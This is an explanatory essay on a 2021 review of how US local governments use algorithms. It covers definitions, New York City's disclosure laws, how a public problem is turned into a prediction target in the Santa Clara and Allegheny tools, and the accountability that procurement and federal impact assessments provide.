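# Karen Levy, Kyla Chasalow and Sarah Riley's review of algorithms in public-sector decision-making

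## What the review is and what it counts as a public-sector algorithm

*Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (2021), by Karen Levy, Kyla Chasalow and Sarah Riley, is a review article about how governments, above all local governments in the United States, use algorithms. Governments use them to plan waste collection, draw up school bus routes, pick out child-welfare cases for closer attention and estimate whether a person awaiting trial will return to court. Levy, Chasalow and Riley wrote the article for other researchers, as a "roadmap" for empirical study, and published it in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*. In their view, public attention went mostly to companies' algorithms, while empirical work on what government systems do, and how well they do it, was only beginning. They present no experiment or dataset of their own, and they report that hardly any evidence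 on effects exists for several subjects, including impact assessments and bans.

Levy, Chasalow and Riley all worked in Cornell University's Department of Information Science when they wrote the review. Levy is a sociologist and lawyer. According to the think tank New America, she spent a fellowship there writing *Data Driven*, a book on the digital surveillance of long-haul truckers. Chasalow and Levy also wrote a 2021 paper on what "representative" means in statistics, politics and machine learning. A Microsoft Ada Lovelace Fellowship supported Riley's work.

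### The life cycle

Levy, Chasalow and Riley organize their review by the life cycle of a system. The first stage is problem formulation, in which officials choose a public problem and restate it as something a computer can calculate. The data that agencies already hold limit the problems officials can pose. The government then acquires the system, often through procurement, which means buying it from an outside supplier. The next stage is governance, which includes disclosure rules, impact assessments, budget votes, state mandates and bans. Once the system is running, frontline workers such as caseworkers and judges follow, adjust or ignore its output, and residents and civic groups respond. In the last stage, someone has to check whether the system still works, and then repair it or take it out of service.

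Levy and colleagues call this ordering "an analytic tool rather than a faithful representation of reality". Real projects loop back to earlier steps. An agency may start with data and look for a use for it, and a tool built for one purpose may acquire others. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, describes a recent example. Since 2018, the city's child-welfare agency has used a model to select investigations for an extra quality review. Over time, a growing share of families went into a separate assessment program that the model did not cover. In 2025, as part of routine maintenance, the agency revisited which data to use and whose risk to score. It extended the model to those families and retrained it on newer cases, partly because changes in policy and practice had altered the data.

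### Trained models and written rules

In the simplest sense, an algorithm is a "set of rules that precisely define a sequence of operations", a definition that Levy and colleagues take from a 1971 text and that covers even long division. Machine learning involves two algorithms, and people use the word for either or both. The first, a training algorithm, searches past cases with known outcomes for a pattern that links the facts of each case to its outcome. This produces the second, a learned model, which applies the pattern to the facts of a new case and returns an output, often a prediction.

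New York's child-welfare model illustrates the difference between a training procedure and the model it produces. The agency ran its training procedure on about 815,000 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, and tested the resulting model on another 205,000. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates the likelihood of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. Reviewers can look at about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and they review those with the highest scores. The agency does not show the scores to reviewers or investigators. If the city published only the training code, an outsider would still not know how the model weighs a family's history, because that depends on the records used in training.

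Hand-written rules involve no training. People decide how much each factor counts, and a programmer writes it down. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with Stanford Medical Center's allocation of Covid-19 vaccines, which put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff. Personnel there blamed a "very complex algorithm", although the program had carried out the rules that decision-makers had set. Levy and colleagues argue that invoking an algorithm lets officials put some distance between themselves and an unpopular result.

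Other labels add to the confusion. Artificial intelligence is an umbrella term for computing that aims at tasks thought to require complex cognition, and it can draw attention toward humanlike machines and away from simpler programs that already have important effects. Levy, Chasalow and Riley describe machine learning as essentially a set of statistical techniques for fitting models to data. Some scholars prefer "automated decision-making system", which refers to the function of assisting or replacing human judgment and so also covers written rules. The term a legislature adopts determines which systems regulators can oversee.

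### Does a spreadsheet count?

Levy, Chasalow and Riley adopt a broad working definition of a public-sector algorithm as any technology that uses machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to inform or carry out government actions. They add that researchers should study the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

A housing office's spreadsheet of applicants falls outside the definition if it only stores names. If staff add a formula that awards points for overcrowding, disability and time on the list, and then offer apartments in order of score, the spreadsheet meets the definition because it applies programmed rules and informs a government action. But a formula that totals the office's toner order would seem to qualify too. Levy and colleagues recognize this difficulty. When they discuss purchasing, they distinguish systems for internal management from systems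 that affect people's rights and obligations, but they say explicitly that they do not draw the line. A loose boundary does little harm in a survey of research, but it causes problems in a law that obliges agencies to disclose their algorithms, because officials have to know which systems to list.

New York City ran into this problem. A 2018 local law required a task force on the city's automated decision systems, and Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members that May from city agencies, universities and advocacy groups. Levy and colleagues report that the task force spent its first several months unable to agree on how broadly to define these systems, and debated whether using an Excel spreadsheet qualified. The debate stayed abstract because the city was reluctant to supply data on the systems it was running. Levy and colleagues' source for the failure to agree is the AI Now Institute's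 *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical "shadow report" on the task force.

The official account differs in emphasis. The 2018 law had already supplied a definition, which covered any computerized implementation of an algorithm that makes decisions or helps to make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) found this "difficult to work with as a practical matter" because it covered a potentially unmanageable number of tools, including some that perform routine functions. Members also found that it is not always clear what a "decision" is, since an agency's action may follow from a whole sequence of choices. They kept the definition and recommended that a new central body set priorities, using criteria such as whether a tool handles personal information and how large and lasting its effects on people are. They also recommended that agencies examine their highest-priority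 tools first.

At least one member rejected the idea that breadth was an obstacle. In a statement that MuckRock quoted in *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, this member wrote that the members from outside government had repeatedly argued for a broad definition that could include spreadsheets, depending on the context and purpose of their use. Both the dissenting member and the official report put more weight on how a tool is used than on its software, but for the member use determines whether the tool counts at all, while in the report it determines how soon an agency looks at it.

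### The definition New York adopted

The City Council chose a narrower path in December 2021, two months after the review appeared. In the New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022), an "algorithmic tool" has to pass three tests, as the city's technology office breaks them down:

- it uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or similar methods of data analysis;
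- it makes or helps to make decisions about policies and their implementation;
- those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

The Council excluded spreadsheets, calculators and spellcheckers, along with tools that serve only internal management and have no material effect on the public, so the toner order is not covered. The housing spreadsheet is a harder case because it has a large effect on applicants. But staff set its points by hand, without machine learning or prediction, so it would probably go unreported, although it meets the review's definition. The law therefore covers fewer written rules than the review does. The technology office also noted in October 2024 testimony, transcribed by citymeetings.nyc in *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024), that some algorithmic tools are not AI and some uses of AI are not algorithmic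 tools.

By December 31, each agency must report every tool it used at least once in the previous calendar year. It must give the tool's purpose, the data and their source, how staff use the output, any vendor's role and, if known, when use began. The city compiles the answers by March 31 for the mayor and the Council's speaker. Agencies may not disclose information if doing so would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

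| Calendar year | Agencies reporting tools | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation counted 58 participating agencies for 2025, of which 39 reported no tools. Two offices took part for the first time that year and added two tools in total, so wider participation explains little of the latest rise. The figures still depend on how each agency interprets the three tests, and agencies that took part before may have become more thorough.

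In November 2025 the Council went beyond disclosure and voted 48 to 0 for an office of algorithmic accountability. According to intro.nyc's summary in *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office is to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. The bill became Local Law 188 of 2025, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists two companions, one on standards for agencies' use of AI and one requiring a public list of the systems the office has assessed. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July City & State, in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), found no sign that it existed. A month later McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported that the state comptroller had found the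 city only partway through carrying out recommendations on AI from 2023. The New York City Council used the definition again in its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees.

### Why local government

Local governments run police forces, schools, sanitation and parking, so their systems affect nearly everyone. Levy and colleagues note that there are more than 90,000 local government units, compared with the 50 states often called laboratories of federalism, which gives researchers many settings to study. People with little money, and especially people of color, are more exposed to these systems. They deal with public agencies more than others do, partly because they have fewer private alternatives and partly because the state disproportionately controls them. They often aren't told that an algorithm is involved or given a chance to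 opt out.

Levy, Chasalow and Riley attribute the appeal of algorithms for these governments to financial pressure and public visibility. Transfers from higher levels of government have made up a shrinking share of local revenue for decades, grants come with complicated conditions, and many states cap what localities may raise themselves, as California did with Proposition 13. A system expected to do more with less is therefore attractive. Residents can also often trace a decision about detention, fire inspection or rental assistance to a single office or even a single person, and an official in that position may welcome a method that looks objective.

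This is plausible, but Levy, Chasalow and Riley argue from the general condition of local government and give no figures comparing places that adopted algorithms with places that did not. New York fits only partly. Its agencies report 86 tools even though the city has one of the largest municipal budgets anywhere. But its child-welfare agency uses models where something specific is scarce: reviewers' time in one case, and in another, 100 housing vouchers for families receiving its prevention services. An agency that has to ration something needs an order of priority, even in a city with a large budget.

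### What is new

Cities were trying to make decisions scientifically long before machine learning. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that began in 1948 with research for the US Air Force, later took its methods to city governments, for example in a model for closing fire stations in New York. Expert systems, another mid-century development, automated decisions by encoding specialists' knowledge as logical rules.

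According to Levy and colleagues, algorithmic tools have become more pervasive since then, as governments have built them more deeply into the work of coercing people and distributing benefits. Agencies also collect more data and link more of it together. Machine learning prioritizes prediction over explanation and doesn't rely on rules written by people, which makes its results harder to interpret. Levy and colleagues also mention scale and personalization, which people often attribute to current systems. Scale means that a single tool can repeat the same reasoning, including its flaws, across many decisions. Personalization is the move from planning with aggregate data to sorting individuals and predicting what they will do.

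Of the changes the review describes, the change of method is the clearest break from earlier practice. Written formulas also repeat their flaws in every case, and older eligibility rules also sort people one at a time. An early expert system in a government office would count as a public-sector algorithm under the review's definition, so most of the novelty it describes is a matter of extent. The review's main evidence that these algorithms are pervasive is a report on federal agencies, which does not measure how widely local governments use them.

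### Limits of the method

The article is a narrative synthesis, in which Levy, Chasalow and Riley selected and arranged the literature by their own judgment. Unlike a systematic review, it lists no databases, search terms or criteria for including studies. The number of examples of a problem therefore does not show how common the problem is. Some of the most prominent cases, such as a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a school bus algorithm in Boston, had already attracted a critical book or a public backlash. Systems that drew little attention, whether they worked well or badly, were less likely to be included. The review's statements that evidence is scarce need similar care, because they rest on the informed judgment of three specialists in 2021 and not on a documented search that others could repeat.

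The review's American focus also matters more at some stages of the life cycle than at others. The review includes a few foreign examples, among them an abandoned "smart" waterfront in Toronto, but its discussion of state mandates, federal grants and purchasing rules depends on US institutions. The life cycle is therefore easier to apply in other countries than the legal arguments are.

The review predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots in government offices. City & State found that at least one New York agency and four mayoral offices had reported using ChatGPT for jobs such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions. The city also ran its own $500,000 chatbot, whose faults included advising business owners to break the law, until Mayor Zohran Mamdani scrapped it in 2026. Most systems in the review have a fairly definite task, such as ranking cases by a predicted outcome,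 so the review's questions about who chose that outcome suit them well. An employee can use the same chatbot for a press release and a benefits file. The review's definition still covers a chatbot whenever its text informs a government action, so its status, like a spreadsheet's, depends on how it is used. New York's offices disclosed their email drafting in the city's report on algorithmic tools, although it is hard to see which of the public's rights or benefits this use materially affects.

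## How a public problem becomes a prediction

Homelessness has many causes and no single measure, but a predictive model needs one measurable outcome. Levy and colleagues describe a series of steps from the problem to that outcome. Officials and developers make a policy choice at each step, often while treating it as a technical one.

The first step is to narrow the problem. Policy scholars call problems such as poverty "wicked" when they have no clear boundaries or obvious solutions and people's interests in them conflict. Governments tend to choose a part of the problem that they can measure and that is politically acceptable. For example, a county can calculate which homeless residents should come first for a fixed number of apartments, even though it has no formula for ending homelessness, but people then stop asking how many apartments to build. Levy and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks,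 who argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that algorithms turn a debate about what people owe one another into a search for efficiency. The choice also depends on who defines the problem, since residents may see a housing shortage where an agency sees fraud or rising costs.

Next, developers choose a target variable, the outcome the model will predict. The outcome that matters is often missing from an agency's records, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. They also choose the inputs. Some models use a "deficit-based approach", which counts signs of risk and leaves out signs of stability. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a sharply critical article, describes the 279 variables in New York's first child-welfare score. These include the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and past contact with the agency, even if investigators had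 found no abuse or neglect. Finally, someone has to decide which kind of error is worse, and whether to use a prediction at all.

Levy and colleagues accept that this process also has an advantage. A developer has to write down whether cost, suffering or the chance of recovery counts most, which a caseworker who ranks applicants by judgment may never do. This gives lawyers and advocates something specific to dispute, provided the government discloses the choice and allows time to debate it. Not every algorithm needs a prediction. In one project that Levy and colleagues describe, researchers used the stated preferences of donors, recipients and others involved to build a system for allocating food donations, and there was no "correct" allocation to compare it with.

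### The Silicon Valley Triage Tool

Santa Clara County, California, had too few subsidized apartments with support services for its homeless residents. In *Prioritizing Homeless Assistance Using Predictive Algorithms*, Toros and Flaming (2018) describe the tool they built to prioritize people for this housing. They linked records from seven county agencies and used data on 57,259 people, roughly 55 percent of those who were homeless there between 2007 and 2012. Their target variable was whether a person would be among the costliest 10 percent in the following year, counting spending on hospitals, ambulances, jail, mental health care and other public services. This group accounted for about 61 percent of public spending on homelessness. Housing these people first would save the most money, which the county could spend on housing others.

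The model is a logistic regression, which adds up 38 weighted variables about a person and converts the total into a probability. An arrest in the past two years raises the odds of high cost by 74 percent, so it moves a person up the list for an apartment. Two or more months of food stamps lower the odds by 32 percent. In a test on later data, 67 percent of the 1,000 people with the highest scores were in the costliest tenth, as were 51 percent of those with scores in the top 5 percent.

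Levy and colleagues call the choice to predict cost an ethical decision that may be justifiable. High cost may go with high need, but the tool could pass over young people who cost little now and will suffer more later. It could also disadvantage women, immigrants and minorities if they use fewer services for reasons unrelated to need. Toros and Flaming's data support part of this concern. Women made up 42 percent of the high-cost group and 54 percent of everyone else, so about 8 percent of women were in the costliest tenth, compared with about 12 percent of men. The records do not show whether the women needed housing less. Toros and Flaming call their tool "fair" and "objective", but they also write that public costs are "closely linked to (but not identical with)" a person's distress.

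An invented example shows how much the choice of what to predict matters. Suppose a county has one apartment and three applicants. Applicant A is a man in his fifties who avoids shelters and moves between the emergency room, jail and the street. Applicant B has a chronic illness and an unsteady job. Applicant C is 22, healthy, and uses no public service except the shelter.

| Applicant (invented) | Expected public cost next year | Chance of returning to a shelter | Same chance with an apartment |
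|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | 15% | 5% |
| B | $25,000 | 40% | 5% |
| C | $6,000 | 70% | 50% |

Ranking by cost gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by the likelihood of returning to a shelter, a target that researchers have used in another housing model, gives C, B, A. Both predictions could be perfectly accurate, but neither measures how much the apartment would lower each person's chance of returning. A county that wants to prevent the most returns would have to estimate that effect. It is 35 percentage points for B, 20 for C and 10 for A, so the county should choose B.

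The tool that Destination: Home released with the county in 2016 is "no longer active", according to the organization's *Silicon Valley Triage Tool*. The local housing system now uses the VI-SPDAT, an assessment of vulnerability.

### How a small change in the objective can reverse the order

In the invented example, the two targets were plainly different. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, show mathematically that the order can also reverse when two planners have nearly the same aim. In their model, a family has a steady net income, meaning earnings minus regular expenses, and a reserve of savings. Shocks such as a medical bill or a lost paycheck arrive at random and reduce the reserve. If it ever falls below zero, the family experiences "ruin". For a family that starts with no savings and whose net income exceeds its average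 losses, the formula is simple:

probability of ruin = βμ / c

Here β is the expected number of shocks per month, μ is their average size and c is monthly net income.

A planner with a limited budget for raising incomes might want to minimize the highest probability of ruin in the population. This planner helps families in order of βμ/c. Another planner might want to minimize the expected number of ruined families. If every family counts equally, this planner helps families in order of βμ/c², because an extra dollar does more for a family with a small income.

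In an invented example, one family nets $1,000 a month and loses an average of $600 a month to shocks, so its probability of ruin is 60 percent. A second family nets $400 and loses $200, so its probability is 50 percent. A subsidy of $100 a month would lower the first family's risk to about 55 percent or the second family's to 40 percent. The first planner gives the money to the first family, because otherwise the highest risk stays at 60 percent. The second planner gives it to the second family, because that lowers the expected number of ruined families from 1.10 to 1.00, while subsidizing the first family would lower it only to about 1.05.

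Abebe and colleagues compare ranking families by income, by probability of ruin, and by the second planner's rule. For any two of these rankings, there are populations in which one is the exact reverse of the other. This proves that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur among real families. When the rankings by income and by probability of ruin agree and all families count equally, the third ranking agrees as well. The model assumes that families do not change their spending in response to the subsidy. It also assumes that the planner already knows every family's income and reserves, so better data would not remove the reversals. An agency could check for the problem by ranking its actual applicants under each objective before it adopts one.

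### Proxies in fire stations and child welfare

When the RAND Corporation modeled fire station closures in New York, the outcomes that mattered were deaths, injuries and property damage. These were relatively rare and depended partly on things outside the fire department's control, so the modelers used response time instead, the interval between an alarm and a truck's arrival. Lieutenants measured it with stopwatches. Levy and colleagues, who take the case from Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010), point out that response time doesn't measure success in fighting the fire, and that uncooperative firefighters fudged the figures.

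In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the proxies for child maltreatment recorded other people's decisions. Since August 2016, the county's call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The tool covers reports of neglect, such as inadequate housing or poor hygiene, but not physical or sexual abuse, which the county investigates separately. Because maltreatment is hard to observe directly, the version that Eubanks studied instead predicted whether the child would be reported again (re-referral) or placed in foster care. Re-referral depends on whoever makes the call, and people disproportionately reported Black and biracial families. The agency and the courts decide on foster placement. A maltreated child whom nobody reported would have looked like a safe child in the training data.

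The county has since revised the tool. The second version dates from December 2018, after an independent evaluation, and predicts foster placement (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. A judge's order is a more demanding standard than a phone call, but it is still an official decision. New York's model has a similar limit because its target, a substantiated allegation, depends on what investigators conclude.

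The tool is still in use. In *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press investigation, Ho and Burke (2022) questioned its reliability and warned that it could harden racial disparities. They also noted that Illinois had dropped a similar tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has posted a reply disputing several of their points, along with a response to Eubanks's book, on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Levy and colleagues give mainly the critical side of the case because they rely on Eubanks's account.

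Two kinds of bias affect data like Allegheny's, and they need different remedies. Selection bias arises when the records cover some people better than others. The county had data from welfare offices, Medicaid, public mental health services and the jail, but not from the private doctors whom richer families use. In Eubanks's words, the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". Better data collection can reduce this bias. Historical bias remains even when the records are complete and accurate, because they describe a past that people may not want to repeat. If courts had removed children from Black families more readily than from white families in similar circumstances, a perfect record of removals would still contain that pattern, and the model would reproduce it. Levy and colleagues therefore regard even the decision to use historical data as a policy choice.

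### After a system goes into use

A model can become less accurate over time, or agencies can find other uses for its data. A model's output can also shape the data that developers later use to train it. Predictive policing is the standard example of this feedback loop. In an invented example, two neighborhoods have equal drug use, but police patrolled one more heavily in the past, so the records show 60 arrests there and 40 in the other. If the department divides ten patrols in the same proportion and each patrol makes ten arrests, the next year's records again show 60 and 40, which seems to confirm the forecast. If it sends every patrol to the neighborhood with more arrests, the records show 100 and 0. Levy and colleagues cite research on the same mechanism in drug enforcement, where arrest data overrepresent Black neighborhoods.

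A measure can also become less useful once people make it a target, as when schools teach to the test. This is known as Goodhart's law.

A model can also become outdated because the world changes. Suppose a county trains a model to predict missed court dates and then starts sending text-message reminders. More people come to court, but the model's risk scores are still based on how people behaved without reminders. Legal scholars John Logan Koepke and David Robinson call such outputs "zombie predictions". A shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic can have the same effect, as can using the model in a place with a different population. Agencies can address the problem by retraining the model, as New York's child-welfare agency did in 2025, but someone has to notice the change and pay for the work. Levy and colleagues point to sunset clauses, which end a program unless officials renew it, as a way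 to force a review.

Function creep is the spread of a technology or dataset to purposes beyond the original one, especially without open debate. In Pasco County, Florida, the school board collected data on students to support their education, and the state child-welfare department collected data to protect their well-being. The sheriff's office combined both with its own records and kept a list of students it considered most likely to "fall into a life of crime". The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that the children and their parents did not know about the list. The sheriff's office later ended its wider program of predicting offenders, and in 2024 it settled a federal lawsuit by residents and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights.

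### Work from 2026 on ranking and scarcity

Later research adds the rule that turns scores into allocations to the review's list of choices. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, where an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, with weighted allocation, where each category receives a fixed share of the budget. Moon and Guha prove that if social groups are spread unevenly across the categories, the relative gap between groups under strict ranking can grow without limit as resources become scarce.

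They illustrate this with October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city, where refugee claimants are more common among homeless families than among single adults. If the city has housing for 5 percent of shelter residents and serves families first, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants and 4.4 percent of other residents receive housing. An official might consider this gap of about one percentage point acceptable, but to a person waiting for housing, it means refugee claimants have a 26 percent better chance of getting it. Reserving 70 percent of the housing for families and 30 percent for single adults reduces the relative gap to 13 percent.

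Moon and Guha chose those shares arbitrarily for a hypothetical example. Whether the gap is unfair also depends on whether families should come first. But the example contains no prediction errors, so it strengthens the review's argument that even accurate predictions leave policy questions open. Moon and Guha mention lotteries as an alternative with a stronger claim to procedural fairness, but acknowledge that a lottery may be unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

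Other recent work concerns the first step, deciding what the problem is. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarizes a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who can receive social support. They argue that AI changes how governments define social problems and who deserves help, as well as making existing policy more efficient. This extends the review's argument outside the United States. But because the study covers only one system, it leaves open how much of the effect comes from AI and how much would come from any means test that turns poverty into data.

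Narrowing a public problem to a prediction can leave out whether a city has the means to act on it. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), the public policy scholar Ben Green recalls helping to build a model in Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. The city lacked the money to repair or demolish them, and the project's web platform stopped working soon after the team handed it over.

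### Is an imperfect prediction still an improvement?

Agencies have to allocate help somehow, and the existing method may be worse than a flawed model. Toros and Flaming write that supportive housing programs often choose tenants through crude screening based on what applicants report about themselves. About five in ten people with the top 5 percent of scores on their tool were high-cost, while about one in ten would be if people were chosen at random. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny County's human services department, makes a similar case in remarks quoted by the National Criminal Justice Association. She says workers should not have to make some 15,000 screening decisions a year on very poor information. Levy and colleagues agree that a model built on historical data may sometimes improve decisions, but say even the best available model can have an unacceptable level of error.

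This is a strong reason not to reject a tool merely because it makes mistakes. But the choice of target is still a problem, because comparing a tool with existing practice also requires an outcome to compare them on. If Allegheny's model forecasts children's removals from the home better than screeners do, it is better at predicting judges' decisions, but showing that it protects more children from harm would take separate evidence.

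The Triage Tool's benefits are also uncertain because the estimated savings depend on how much housing reduces the use of other services. Toros and Flaming estimated that housing the 1,000 people with the highest scores would have saved more than $19,000 per person in 2011, after paying for the housing. They assumed, using figures from Los Angeles, that housing costs $17,000 a year and cuts the use of other services by 68 percent among the costliest tenth. For the larger group in the top 5 percent, the savings disappear if the cut is only 40 percent. Toros and Flaming write that judging whether a program works requires a control group of people who did not receive it, and their estimate has none.

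Any benefit also depends on whether staff act on the scores. Wildeman (2026) found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match the scores.

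## Accountability for algorithms that governments buy and use

Levy and colleagues never define accountability, but their use of the word implies that people should be able to find out who made a choice, on what grounds, and how to contest it. For example, Santa Clara County's Triage Tool ranked homeless people by how much they were likely to cost the public, and a resident who disagreed with that choice would want to know all three. When they discuss purchasing, Levy and colleagues ask who is responsible for a system, who has discretion over its design and who makes the policy. They value administrative procedures that make agencies document their evidence and deliberations in a record that courts can review. Their examples of legal challenges include defendants who could not dispute a risk score because they did not know how it worked.

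Transparency means only that information is available, and Levy and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. An agency may disclose source code, training data, contracts, budgets or its reasons for a particular action, and people can learn different things from each. It could publish all of a model's code without explaining why it chose the target variable or giving residents a way to object. A judge could also hold the agency to account by examining a vendor's model in private and ordering the agency to stop using it, even though the public would learn almost nothing about the model.

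### How a purchase can make policy

The review's main argument about purchasing comes from Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Design choices can be policy choices, because they can affect people's rights or decide who receives a scarce resource.
2. When an agency makes substantive policy, administrative law often requires it to keep records, give reasons and involve the public.
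3. Procurement is often exempt from these requirements. It has its own rules, but they mainly protect fair competition among vendors.
4. An agency can therefore make policy by buying software, without the usual safeguards, and can leave the choice to the vendor.

The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* gives an example from criminal sentencing. A state bought software that took gender into account. The evidence suggested that the vendor had decided how it should do so, and it was not evident that officials had deliberated about the question. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a tool that ignores gender tends to overstate their risk, but a tool that includes it can give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. Legislators could reasonably disagree about which is fairer.

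The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are qualified with "can" and "often", so the argument establishes that there is a risk, not how frequently it occurs. The exemption also varies from place to place, since some cities require a council vote on every contract. An agency that builds its own model can make the same unrecorded choices if it treats the work as internal management. Buying a model adds a difficulty, because the people who made the choices work for a company.

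Levy and colleagues accept that what Mulligan and Bamberger call the "procurement mindset" may be appropriate for cybersecurity software and other tools of internal management. They still want some scrutiny of such tools, citing a BBC report on Covid-19 results that went missing because of Excel.

Levy and colleagues do not say how to distinguish internal tools from public-facing ones, which is difficult in cases like New York's child-welfare model. The agency uses the model to check its own investigators' work, but the model also determines which families' cases get a second look, and that could change what happens to a child. The model would be exempt under a rule based on who sees its output, but probably not under one based on whom it affects.

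### Tools that never reach a purchasing office

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) examined how cities acquire these systems in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities, most of them in technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI.

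In a full procurement, a city asks for proposals, employees score the bids, and the city and vendor negotiate a contract. Officials can use each step to ask what a model predicts and how often it is wrong. Cities acquire many AI tools without going through these steps. They let employees spend up to a certain amount at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card, so a cheap subscription needs no competitive bidding. In some cities, employees don't have to tell anyone else about the purchase. Other tools are free or donated, as when Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software. A city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses.

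Price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool, but cities set spending thresholds on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. One official recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger worry that purchasing rules are too weak a check on policy choices, but those rules may not even apply to a free tool.

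Even when a government formally buys a tool, the vendor may not answer its questions. Vendors cited intellectual property when they refused to describe their training data or report accuracy for different demographic groups. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and found that its contract allowed five support calls. In a city where AI review was mandatory, an IT director turned down a company that called basic performance figures "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools if employees report them.

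Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. Their interviews make this plausible, but without a count of purchases, the proportion is unknown. They recruited participants through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Employees in the smaller cities felt less prepared, which suggests that local governments are typically less prepared than this sample.

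### Records requests

Anyone can ask a government for documents under open records laws. Levy and colleagues describe a study in which the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used these laws to request records on tools for pretrial release, child welfare, policing and teacher evaluation. The replies showed that governments did not fully understand their own systems.

This is useful to know, but it is also the method's main weakness, because a government cannot release what its vendor never supplied. Vendors can claim trade-secret exemptions, and some agencies interpret these broadly because they too prefer secrecy. Levy and colleagues quote Mulligan as saying that the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter keeps the raw data and gives the city of Oakland reports. Even a complete reply usually comes after the system is in use, when it is too late to influence the design.

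### Impact assessments

Levy and colleagues describe proposals for algorithmic impact assessments, which borrow from environmental law. Under these proposals, an agency documents a system's purpose, likely effects and alternatives before acquiring or using it, and may have to answer public comments. At best, this makes officials think ahead and gives affected communities a way to take part in the decision, but it can also amount to no more than paperwork. In 2021 there was very little evidence on which of these happens in practice.

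The US federal government now requires assessments of its own agencies' riskier uses of AI. The rules in force are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's version but kept many of its safeguards. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to housing and public services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must document:

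- its purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- costs and a schedule for reassessment;
- comments from an independent reviewer, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The signature identifies who is responsible, and the rest of the document gives the reasons. The memorandum offers less to people who want to contest a system. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, appeals are available only "when appropriate", and under its own terms the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Agencies can also waive requirements or exempt small pilots. The memorandum does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people, although they meet the review's definition of a public-sector algorithm.

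Agencies had to apply the safeguards by April 3, 2026, or stop using the AI. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

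An agency can also escape the requirement by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries in the government's public lists of its AI across several years. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were outside the high-impact category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments for them. Agencies did not have to explain the change for 28 of these uses, and for 18 of those 28 they gave no explanation. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that did require a justification. Two of the department's offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but only one classified it as high-impact.

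Some reclassifications are probably correct. The Department of Energy moved Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant, out of the category, and most of what such an assistant does has little effect on anyone's rights. But outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from an evasion when the agency gives no reason.

Das and colleagues also found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 45 percent. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the blanks. According to FedScoop, the department later filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, so the gap may have narrowed considerably.

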